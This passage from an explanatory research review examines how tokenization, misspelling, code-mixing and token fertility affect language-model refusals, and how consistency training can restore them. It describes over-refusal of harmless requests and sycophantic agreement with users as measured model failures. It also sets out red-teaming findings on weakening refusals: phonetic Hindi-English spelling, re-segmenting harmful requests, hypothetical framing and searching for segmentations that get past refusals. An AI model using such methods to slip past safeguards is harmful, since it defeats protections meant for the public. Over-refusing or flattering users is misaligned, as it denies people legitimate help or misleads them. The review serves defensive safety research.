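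Models with dropout at both stages usually did best, and their advantage was largest when they were trained on only 100 megabytes of text. Dropout in fine-tuning alone gave smaller and less consistent gains, with almost none in finding names. On the smallest fine-tuning set, a tenth of the paraphrase data, models with dropout only in fine-tuning did worse than models trained without dropout. This disadvantage disappeared with more fine-tuning data.

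Visser and colleagues suspect that dropout produces useful alternative segmentations too rarely. Some segmentations match a word's meaningful parts, such as its stem and ending, much better than the canonical one does, but many of the best appeared in fewer than 5% of dropout samples, so a short fine-tuning run might include few of them. To test this, the researchers inserted such segmentations during fine-tuning. Average scores on two tasks rose by 0.4% and 0.6% for models pretrained with canonical segmentations, and by about 0.1% on both for models pretrained with dropout. These gains fit their explanation but are tiny, and English paraphrase scores fell slightly.

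Refusal training resembles the case that went wrong, because it usually adds a fairly small dataset to a model with canonical pretraining. But Steger and colleagues' Llama model also had canonical pretraining, and fine-tuning on random segmentations did not lower its accuracy on canonical questions. It was pretrained on far more text than the BERT models, so it had probably already learned much more about the pieces of words. The comparison is also less worrying because Visser and colleagues measured ordinary task performance, which can stay flat or fall slightly while robustness to unfamiliar segmentations improves.

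Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned newer models on several segmentations of each text and found that this reduced the losses from re-segmentation. Training on English alone improved robustness in other languages too, although deliberately sampling a diverse set of segmentations gave the best overall results. If refusals behaved the same way, developers might not need re-segmented refusal data in every language.

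### What would have to hold for refusals

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that some models refused re-segmented requests less reliably. It speculated that using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning could teach them to refuse consistently, but did not test this. In 2026, the research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* still listed as an open question whether training a model to respond consistently across segmentations would protect its alignment. Existing datasets don't provide this training incidentally. Li, Liu and Wu (2026) surveyed three public alignment datasets in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* and found no deliberately fragmented inputs.

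The Language Game's training and test questions share the same six types and draw on common English words, so only the particular words and the segmentation are new. A harmful request can also concern a subject that no refusal example mentioned. For the puzzle results to carry over to refusals, a model would have to recognize the harm in an unfamiliar request that is also split into unfamiliar tokens. Learning that [peng, uin] means the same as [p, enguin] should help with any request, but learning to refuse particular fragments would help only with requests that contain them.

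The result would also have to hold for open-ended writing, not just multiple choice. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only question answering. They compared the probabilities of fixed options and never had the model write an answer. In one respect, refusing is easier than solving a puzzle, because the same short reply suits almost any harmful request. But a model can start to refuse and then comply later in the same response, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

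Safety also requires a much higher standard than accuracy in the worst case. Keeping 69.6% accuracy is impressive for a model that would otherwise keep 6.1%. But a model that refused 70% of harmful requests under the worst segmentation would still answer 30% of them, and someone running it on their own computer could keep trying other segmentations. Training on random segmentations might therefore be more useful against accidental changes in segmentation than against a determined search for one that gets past the model's refusals.

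Such accidents can happen even on hosted services, because a model also takes its own output tokens as input, and those aren't always canonical. In preliminary experiments for *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, one non-canonical token in a model's output made the next word about two to three times as likely to be non-canonical. No one knows whether this ever affects refusals.

Finally, developers would have to vary the right data. Most instruction data consists of harmless requests with helpful answers, and a developer could randomize these, the harmful requests, or both. No experiment has compared the options, but the earlier findings on fluency and refusal suggest what to expect:

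| Requests with random segmentation | Likely effect on re-segmented requests |
|---|---|
| Harmless only | The model understands them better and answers more fluently, including harmful ones |
| Harmful only | The model refuses more often, including harmless ones |
| Both | The model comes closest to its behaviour on canonical requests |

Randomizing the segmentation of only the harmless requests could make a model less safe. A developer might do this for reasons unrelated to safety, such as improving spelling or arithmetic, and then add ordinary refusal training. The model would become better at reading re-segmented harmful requests without being trained to refuse them.

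### Possible costs

If only harmful requests in the training data have unusual segmentations, the model can lower its loss by treating unusual segmentation as a reason to refuse. This would be a new example of the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues describe. People who type ordinary English would rarely notice, because their text is split into canonical tokens. But misspellings, rare names and languages with high tokenizer fertility also produce many short fragments, even in canonical form. A model that had learned to associate fragments with harm might refuse harmless requests of these kinds.

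*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model only on harmful prompts with refusals quickly taught it to refuse everything, including harmless prompts. The researchers therefore mixed harmful prompts into mostly harmless instruction data. Refusal training on random segmentations would need the same precaution, with both the harmful and the harmless prompts randomly segmented.

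Over-refusal is also hard to remove afterwards without losing some of the refusals that developers want. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested ways to make four Llama models less sensitive to words that trigger refusals. Rephrasing the prompt and reducing the models' attention to those words both made the models answer many more safe requests, but also more unsafe ones. The trade-off was milder for Llama 3.1 8B than for older models.

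Random segmentation also makes training sequences longer. BPE-dropout at its usual setting lengthened Provilkov and colleagues' training text by about a quarter, and StochasTok at a split rate of 1 can double the number of tokens. The extra computation is modest if random segmentation is used only during fine-tuning, and there is none after training because the finished model uses canonical tokens.

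The downside is greater in pretraining, where the model also has to predict random segmentations. Steger and colleagues measured it with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Pretraining their small model with StochasTok at a split rate of 0.5 raised perplexity on canonical text from 30 to 53. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since the model has to reserve some probability for other ways of segmenting the same words. On text split at the same rate as in training, perplexity fell from 475 to 30.

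Task scores changed less. On the TokSuite questions, the model's accuracy with canonical tokens fell from 37.5% to 36.2%, while its accuracy with StochasTok segmentations rose from 29.7% to 35.4%. With canonical tokens, accuracy dropped from 59% to 41% on questions with contractions but rose from 29% to 41% on questions with typing errors from neighbouring keys. Each of these groups is small, so the figures are rough. The gain on typing errors is still interesting because the researchers varied only the segmentation in training, without adding misspellings.

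## Teaching a model to treat misspelled requests like standard ones

Unlike random segmentation, informal spelling changes the text of a request, so re-encoding the text on the server offers no protection. Many people spell informally without trying to get past a refusal. Hindi speakers often mix English with Hindi written in Latin letters, a practice called code-mixing, and the Hindi words have no agreed Latin spelling. *"Hinglish" Language* (2019) gives the example of the word for "love", which people write as "pyaar", "pyar" or "pyr".

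In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) found that mixing Hindi into harmful requests and spelling some words phonetically made Llama 3 8B refuse less often, while its answers stayed relevant. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 0.06 in English to 0.34 with Hindi mixed in and 0.63 with phonetic spelling as well. Each rate covers 460 requests, answered at six levels of sampling randomness and judged by GPT-4o mini.

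Aswal and Jaiswal argue that tokenization is the root cause. The tokenizer, they say, breaks misspelled sensitive words into harmless-looking fragments, so the model can still interpret the request, but the fragments don't trigger a refusal. They looked for evidence of this inside Llama 3, then trained the model to counteract the effect.

### Which tokens push the model towards refusing

Input attribution gives each token a share of the credit for a particular output. Aswal and Jaiswal used integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a neutral baseline input to the real one and records how strongly the output responds to each token along the way:

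score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient of F with respect to token i, on the path from b to x)

Here x is the real input, b is the baseline, and F measures how strongly the model favours the chosen output. The scores add up to F(x) − F(b), the total effect of the input. The chosen output was a refusal, so a high score means the token pushed the model towards refusing.

In standard English and in conventionally spelled mixed text, words such as "hate" and "discrimination" had high scores from the embedding layer into the middle of the network. In the phonetic version, "hate" reached the model as "ha" and "et", which had low scores.

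This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis used only requests that Llama mostly refused in mixed text but mostly answered when they were spelled phonetically, so it can't show whether fragmented words also carry less weight when the model still refuses. The plots also omit every score between −0.20 and 0.20. If a whole word scores 0.30 and its two fragments score 0.15 each, the plots show the whole word but omit the fragments, even though the total contribution is the same.

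Only one request is printed in all three versions, and its phonetic version replaces "discrimination" with a Hindi word instead of misspelling it. Several ordinary English words are turned into Hindi too. Aswal and Jaiswal list "speech" among the words that lost weight, but fragmentation can't explain that loss because the word's spelling never changed.

### Where the two forms diverge

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. Aswal and Jaiswal trained one at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests in standard English, then applied it unchanged to the phonetic mixed versions. On English, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On the phonetic text, accuracy depended on depth:

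| Position in Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on phonetic mixed text |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | about 50%, the level of guessing |
| Layers 7 to 17 | about 99% |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 50% |

By the middle layers, then, the model represents a harmful request in much the same way whether it is misspelled or written in standard spelling. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models rebuild split words in their early layers. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) likewise found attention heads in Gemma 2 that use surrounding context to correct typos.

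Attribution scores show that the sensitive words contribute little to a refusal at layers 8 and 16, but a probe at those layers still classifies the request as harmful. Both results are possible if the information is present but the later layers don't use it. In that case, the tokenizer makes the input unfamiliar without hiding the harm, and the problem is what the later layers learned from refusal training.

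The probes have limits. The harmless requests came from a general-purpose instruction dataset, so they differ from the harmful ones in topic. The English probe was already 99% accurate at the embedding layer, before the model had combined any words, which suggests that vocabulary alone separates the two groups. The fall to 50% in the late layers also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information that distinguishes them. If phonetic spelling shifted all the representations in one direction, harmful and harmless requests could end up on the same side of the English probe's boundary and still be easy to tell apart.

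### The repair

The repair uses the model's own behaviour in standard English as the target:

1. Freeze the layers up to 17, where the two forms still look alike.
2. Run the standard English request through the model and keep its next-token probabilities, p_eng, as a fixed target.
3. Run the phonetic mixed version and adjust layers 18 to 32 so that its probabilities, p_mix, move towards the target.

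The full loss has two parts:

loss = α · (average over the trained layers of 1 − cos(h_eng, h_mix)) + β · τ² · KL(p_eng ‖ p_mix)

The first part compares the internal states h for the two versions and is zero when they point in the same direction. The second part compares the outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p_eng · log(p_eng / p_mix) over all possible next tokens and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Aswal and Jaiswal weighted the parts equally and set τ to 2, which flattens both sets of probabilities so that less likely tokens count for more.

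This loss includes no harmfulness labels or example refusals, so the model learns to refuse the phonetic version of a request only if it already refuses the English version. If it answers the English version, it learns to answer the phonetic one too.

For the test, the researchers used fine-tuned models to convert 521 harmful requests from AdvBench automatically. They also tried each part of the loss alone:

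| Training | Harmful-answer rate | Relevance of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Match internal states only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Match outputs only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Match both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Matching outputs accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Matching internal states restored the probes' accuracy but barely restored refusals, and it left more than half of the answers irrelevant. Probes can therefore be accurate on a model that still answers harmful requests, which weakens the case that the late-layer divergence explains the loss of refusals.

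The repair, which Aswal and Jaiswal describe as causal validation, shows that training the upper layers can restore about half of the missing refusals without changing the tokenizer. But every version trained the same layers, so the experiment can't show that these layers are the right place to intervene. The result also comes from one model and one set of machine-made requests, some of which the conversion garbled. The relevance score of 0.91 leaves out refusals, so it doesn't measure whether the repaired model would refuse harmless misspelled requests.

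### What output matching costs

A larger experiment suggests over-refusal is a real risk. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to disguised harmful requests as it does to the plain versions. Their version of output matching trains the model on its own written response to the plain request instead of the full set of probabilities. On one test, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

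Irpan and colleagues also found that matching outputs restored more refusals than matching internal states. Across two tests, attacks succeeded an average of 5.7% of the time after output matching and 38.1% after matching internal states. But the output-matched model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, while the other model answered 88.3%. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help the output-matched model answer more of these requests. They trained only on requests that the model refused in plain form, because the method can also make a model consistently unsafe.

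General ability can also decline. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model's behaviour in English to teach it to refuse in other languages. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with two versions of the teacher. Unsafe and unusable responses both count as failures.

| Extra information given to the teacher | Safety failures | General knowledge | Mathematics |
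|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| English version of the request | 7.0% | 30.3% | 16.0% |
| English version, plus an instruction to reason in English and answer in the user's language | 2.0% | 48.2% | 58.1% |

Using the English version alone improved safety but made the model much worse at mathematics. Aswal and Jaiswal's target is similar because it comes from the English request with no added instruction. A relevance score on harmful requests wouldn't detect a decline in mathematical ability. Matching English outputs may also teach the model to reply in English to people who write in a mixture of languages.

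An alternative is to train the model on refusals written by a different model. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini unintentionally compromised their safety.

### Whether the tokenizer is the root cause

Aswal and Jaiswal's results for all four text models fit their explanation only in part:

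| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and phonetic | Relevance, mixed and phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Phonetic spelling made Gemma and Mistral slightly less likely to give a harmful answer, probably because they understood the requests less well. For Llama, half of the total increase in harmful answers came from mixing alone, before the researchers misspelled the sensitive words.

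Mixing languages doesn't fragment text much. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.61 tokens per word for mixed Hindi and English and 1.36 for English, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026). GPT-4o mini uses the same tokenizer, yet it gave harmful answers more than twice as often when requests mixed languages.

In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) mixed English with ten other languages but kept conventional spelling, which makes theirs the most useful comparison. The average harmful-answer rate rose from 27.8% to 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.2% to 72.1% for Mistral 7B. Sensitive words lost attribution here too. In one example, the score of "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 although the word was spelled the same way in both versions. A drop in attribution therefore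 does not by itself indicate fragmentation.

Part of that drop may come from the method. Banerjee and colleagues measured each word's influence on the model's own answer, which was harmless in one case and harmful in the other. Aswal and Jaiswal used a refusal as the output for every version, which makes their scores easier to compare.

Banerjee and colleagues also translated only the most toxic words of an English question. With Bengali, Mistral gave harmful answers to 28% of questions with one toxic word translated and 18% with two, compared with 64% of fully mixed questions. These rates should have been similar if refusal depended mainly on recognizing the toxic words. Translating milder words had a larger effect, averaging about 65% harmful answers across the ten languages, compared with 72% for full mixing. The context around a sensitive word seems to matter more than the word itself,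 though a translation may also be harder to understand than a misspelling.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) found that mixing languages weakens safety even in audio models, although speech has no spelling to fragment. The models that understood the speech well were among the easiest to mislead. The effect of writing Hindi and similar languages in Latin letters is less consistent. In *IndicJR* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested 12 South Asian languages and found that adversarial prompts succeeded less often in Latin letters (0.42) than in native scripts (0.76). However, the tasks in those prompts were harmless, so the lower figure may partly reflect poorer understanding.

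Misspelling also makes text rarer, regardless of the tokenizer. GPT-2's perplexity was 23 on Aswal and Jaiswal's English requests and 420 on their mixed-language requests with phonetic misspellings. Mismatched generalization, the competing explanation for the segmentation results, could therefore weaken refusals here even if every word remained a single token.

Aswal and Jaiswal also framed the requests as hypothetical scenarios, a known way of weakening refusals. All three versions shared this framing, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it may have amplified them. When they tested an older method that mixes many languages, Llama's harmful-answer rate was 0.15 for direct requests and 0.31 for hypothetical ones. In their image experiments, which didn't use this framing, combining language mixing with phonetic spelling raised the rate from about 0.43 to 0.67 for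 Google's Nano Banana Pro but lowered it for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Independent evidence supports a narrower version of the tokenizer explanation. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, showed that refusals in eight recent models depend heavily on individual words. Adding one unrelated harmful word to requests that the models had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points. In Qwen3.5 4B, a word's input embedding predicted its effect on refusal with a rank correlation of 0.78 over 71,583 words, and the late layers produced most of that effect. A misspelling that replaces such a word's usual token with others could plausibly remove the effect, but Zhang and colleagues did not test misspellings.

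Aswal and Jaiswal's study has no control that separates the effect of fragmentation from the effect of rarity. One such control would be a byte-level model with similar refusal training, since a misspelling changes only a few of its input units. If its refusals weakened just as much, subword fragmentation could not be the main cause. Another control would keep the correct spelling in the mixed requests and split only the sensitive words into smaller tokens, which would fragment them without making the text any rarer.

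## Tokens per word and safety across languages

Mixing Hindi with English barely raises the number of tokens per word (fertility), but text written entirely in an Indian script can need several times as many tokens as English. GPT-2's tokenizer uses about 11 tokens for a typical Nepali word and 1.3 for an English one. If splitting words into more tokens weakens refusals, models should be least safe in the languages with the highest fertility. Two studies from 2026 found correlations that fit this prediction, although neither measured refusal directly. The languages with the highest fertility also tend to have the least training text, so the tokenizer's effect is hard to isolate.

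### Why some languages need more tokens

The best-known reason some languages need more tokens per word is the tokenizer's training text. A language that rarely appears in that text gets few long tokens, and the extreme case is a tokenizer trained only on English.

Text encoding can add to the differences in tokens per word between languages. UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Byte-level BPE therefore needs two merges to make one Devanagari character a single token. Burmese needs about 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content, a ratio called its byte premium.

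A less obvious cause is the rule that splits text before BPE begins. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found that adding Nepali text did not lower the fertility of their English–Nepali tokenizer. The tokenizer used GPT-2's splitting rule, which treats an unbroken run of letters as a word. Devanagari and many related scripts write most vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode does not class these marks as letters. The word *nepālī* consists of three consonants, each followed by a vowel sign, so the rule cuts it into six pieces.

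BPE merges tokens only within a piece, so every piece keeps at least one token:

number of tokens ≥ number of pieces after splitting

This sets a minimum fertility that no amount of training text or vocabulary can lower. For Nepali, the minimum is 4.67 tokens per word with GPT-2's rule and 1.14 with a rule that keeps vowel signs attached. Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule, using half English and half target-language text:

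| Language | Minimum with GPT-2's rule | Measured with GPT-2's rule | Measured with vowel signs attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

When the Nepali share of the training text rose from 5% to 95%, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) changed by 1.7% under GPT-2's rule and by 33.9% under the corrected rule. The correction made English fertility about 2% worse because Nepali words took up vocabulary space that English words had used.

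The same problem affects many released tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Splits at vowel signs | Tokens per Nepali word | Tokens per English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | 10.97 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 6.98 | 1.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Yes | 6.57 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 4.29 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 2 | No | 3.13 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.32 | 1.23 |

Llama 3 can go below 4.67 tokens per word because its variant of the rule lets a vowel sign join the letters after it. DeepSeek-V3 has a better rule than Llama 3 but still needs more tokens, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a shortage of Devanagari in its training text. They found letters-only rules in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that they could classify.

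### BPE and unigram in 97 languages

Training tokenizers on the same amount of text in every language would not equalize the number of tokens each language needs for the same content. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language. They compared BPE with unigram tokenizers at seven vocabulary sizes, using 300 megabytes of text per language, and counted the tokens each tokenizer needed for the same translated text. The counts varied widely between languages with both algorithms, though BPE generally needed slightly fewer tokens.

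Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, can be misleading when comparing languages because languages put different amounts of meaning into a word. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, for example, has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer split that word into five tokens, its fertility would be 5. An English tokenizer that kept all six words whole would have a fertility of 1, but it would use six tokens for the same content.

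Arnett and colleagues expected a high byte premium to hurt BPE more than unigram tokenization, because byte-level BPE needs more merges to form a word when each character takes more bytes. Unigram tokenization uses no merges. They tested whether token counts changed with the byte premium differently under the two algorithms and found no significant difference (p = 0.127). Languages with longer encodings also didn't need more tokens overall. An increase of 1 in the byte premium, roughly the difference between English and Greek, was associated with 3.7% fewer tokens.

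This result gives no reason to expect unigram tokenization to remove the disadvantage of scripts with long encodings, though it doesn't prove that the algorithms respond identically. It also applies to tokenizers trained on plenty of text in the language, whereas a multilingual tokenizer trained on little Burmese may leave many characters split into bytes.

Spaces mattered more because most tokenizers can't merge across them, so a language that divides the same content into many short words needs more tokens. At a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, the proportion of spaces accounted for 16% of the variation in token counts. Allowing merges across spaces reduced the differences between languages, as did choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language, but using the same larger vocabulary size for every language did not. Arnett and colleagues didn't train any language models, so their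 results cover only token counts.

### Sycophancy in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to link fertility with a safety-related behaviour, in this case sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. The researchers tested six models on 150 prompts for each of 33 topics in each of 38 languages, for a total of 1.1 million items. In one prompt, a user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

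The models did not write answers. Shah and colleagues gave them two fixed answers, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and scored each by its average log-probability per token:

score(answer) = (1/N) · Σ log p(token i | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer. If the agreeing answer had the higher score, the item counted as sycophantic.

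The languages are grouped as high-resource, low-resource or "zero-shot", the paper's term for five languages almost absent from standard instruction training: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic choices and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap, high-resource to zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
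| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 13.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 29.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | 36.4 |

Shah and colleagues also compared each model's sycophancy rate in a language with its fertility in that language. They describe the correlation as strong and positive for general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They did not find this pattern for Gemma 3 or for Sarvam-M, a model specialized in Indian languages.

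The paper finds that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are exceptions because they are no more sycophantic in low-resource languages, most of which are Indian, than in high-resource ones. It attributes this to their tokenizers, which it says split text in Indian scripts into relatively few tokens, and calls the result causal evidence that alignment depends on vocabulary coverage. But it also reports that both models had alignment training aimed at those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training.

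Another problem is that the fertility figures are inflated for three of the five zero-shot languages. Shah and colleagues count tokens per space-separated word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so their count may treat a whole phrase as one word. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for such languages.

### What the forced choice measures

A model that could not tell the two answers apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time. The zero-shot averages, from 35% to 57%, are mostly closer to 50% than the high-resource averages are, so some of the increase could come from poor comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree.

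This would also explain why the topic made little difference. Mistral's gap was 28.8 points on safety-critical topics and 29.0 on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on safety-critical topics, but a model that understands neither answer would show the same pattern.

Guessing can't explain all of the results, since several models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But answers that agree with the user often repeat the user's words, such as "theft" and "smart people" in the tax example. A model that handles Lao poorly may still predict repeated text easily.

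Averaging an answer's log-probability over its tokens makes the score depend directly on fertility (tokens per word). Suppose one answer has a total log-probability of −30 over 20 tokens and another has −36 over 30 tokens. Their averages are −1.5 and −1.2, so the second answer scores higher, although the model assigns the first about 400 times the probability. The later fragments of a word are often easy to predict, so heavy splitting can raise an answer's average. This could favour either answer, depending on how the tokenizer splits each one.

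Sycophancy also differs from refusal. In most of the prompts, the user asks the model to agree with an opinion, and only four of the 33 topics are safety-critical. A model might agree that clever people avoid taxes and still refuse to explain how to hide income. The disagreeing answers to neutral and controversial prompts are often balanced replies, not refusals. The study therefore shows that one trained behaviour changes across languages, but not how often models would refuse harmful requests.

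### How training data can create a correlation

Shah and colleagues did not test whether fertility predicts sycophancy among languages with equal amounts of training data. Their regression included resource group, language family and script, but not fertility.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that, across languages, the correlations are:

- 0.7 between fertility and safety failures
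- −0.8 between a language's share of the training data and safety failures
- −0.85 between fertility and data share

Fertility looks like a good predictor of failures. A partial correlation measures how much of that relationship remains after accounting for data share:

(0.7 − (−0.85)(−0.8)) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.02 / 0.316 ≈ 0.06

Data share alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 between fertility (tokens per word) and failures, so fertility explains almost nothing beyond what data share already does. After controlling for fertility, data share still has a correlation of about −0.54 with failures.

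If scarce data caused failures only by raising fertility (tokens per word), the pattern would be reversed. Data share would no longer predict failures after controlling for fertility, but fertility still would.

The result is sensitive to small changes. If the first correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.38. With 38 languages, the 95% confidence interval for a measured correlation of 0.7 is about 0.49 to 0.83, so a sample of this size could easily hide a moderate effect of fertility or show one that isn't there.

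Changing the number of tokens per word while holding the data constant would give clearer evidence, and the vowel-sign rule makes this possible. Regmi and colleagues trained small English–Nepali models with 268 million parameters. At equal computation, the model with the corrected rule used 4.4% fewer bits per byte on Nepali than the model without it. When both were trained on the same text, the corrected model's lead was less than 1%, but the other model used 59% more computation. Fragmentation may make a language harder to learn even when the amount of text is the same, though they ran each condition only once. They gave the models no refusal training.

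### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, did account for data share. They studied how Qwen3 32B represents its role as an assistant in 31 languages. In each language, they asked the model 50 questions, first with no special instructions and then with instructions to play each of 30 roles, such as a soldier or an alien. They recorded the model's internal activations and averaged them over the tokens of its responses. For each language, they then calculated an assistant axis:

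axis = average activation as ordinary assistant − average activation in a role

The axis is an arrow from the model's role-playing state to its ordinary one. Yoo and colleagues compared two of its properties:

- The norm is the arrow's length. A small norm means that the ordinary assistant and the roles look similar inside the model.
- The cosine similarity to English measures whether the arrow points the same way as the English one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

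Cosine similarity with English ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so random variation between runs can't explain most of Swahili's difference from English.

Yoo and colleagues measured each language's data share by its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The first two rows below show rank correlations (ρ), and the last two show coefficients from a regression that included both fertility and data share.

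| | Norm | Cosine similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility alone | −0.755 | −0.875 |
| Data share alone | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Fertility, accounting for data share | Not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |
| Data share, accounting for fertility | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |

As in the invented example, fertility alone correlates strongly with the norm but adds nothing detectable once the regression includes data share. Fertility still predicts cosine similarity after data share is included, with a coefficient nearly as large as that of data share.

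The remaining association could be a real effect of fragmentation, but there are other explanations. Qwen's training data is not public, so Common Crawl is only a stand-in for it. Developers usually train a tokenizer on text similar to the model's own training data, so fertility may reflect aspects of Qwen's language mix that Common Crawl misses. Another explanation, which Yoo and colleagues point out, is that averaging over many fragments with little meaning could itself lower both measures, even if the model's persona were the same.

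The way the study measured fertility may also have affected the result. It counted tokens per character because four of the languages don't separate words with spaces. This makes Chinese look more fragmented than English, since one Chinese character can stand for a whole word. Chinese also had an unusually low similarity to English (0.621) despite its large web share, so its high token count would make fertility appear to matter more. When the study used tokens per word on the 26 languages with spaces, the coefficient of data share for cosine similarity rose from 0.485 to 0.649.

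Yoo and colleagues tested harmful requests framed as role-play in nine languages. Shifting the model's activations along the assistant axis towards the ordinary assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 58%. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether the number of tokens per word predicts refusals. They cite earlier work that found that the internal directions for refusal in 14 languages are nearly parallel, so a model could represent its persona differently in two languages and still refuse in much the same way.

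### Refusals in Indian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) measured refusals more directly. Native speakers translated 500 prompts, both harmful and harmless, into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's responses to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

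That figure understates the models' consistency, because one different label among the 12 responses counts as disagreement. If each response independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The labels also overlap, since the judge's instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal as safe.

Refusals were often more common in languages with fewer resources, including Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. This would be unexpected if fragmentation simply hid harmful words and weakened refusal. Models may refuse requests they can't interpret, or safety training may have made them more likely to refuse unfamiliar text.

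Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked whether the tokenizer could explain the inconsistency, but they used the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, two encoder models that were not among the ten they tested. These tokenizers produced no unknown tokens and averaged 1.325 and 1.469 tokens per word, respectively. The tested models may split the same text very differently. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, for example, averages 6.57 tokens per Nepali word. The absence of unknown tokens is weak evidence against such splitting, because a byte-level tokenizer can represent any text and still split it into tiny pieces.

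Fertility may have affected the labels without changing how the models decide whether to refuse. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited every response to 200 tokens, which is enough for about 160 words of English but only 30 of Nepali with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, and 86 words of Nepali with GPT-4o's. The judge labelled one Kannada response ambiguous partly because it was incomplete, so some of the ambiguous labels may be due to the limit. The highest rate of ambiguous labels was 53.8%, for the older Qwen 1.5 in Odia.

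### Translation quality

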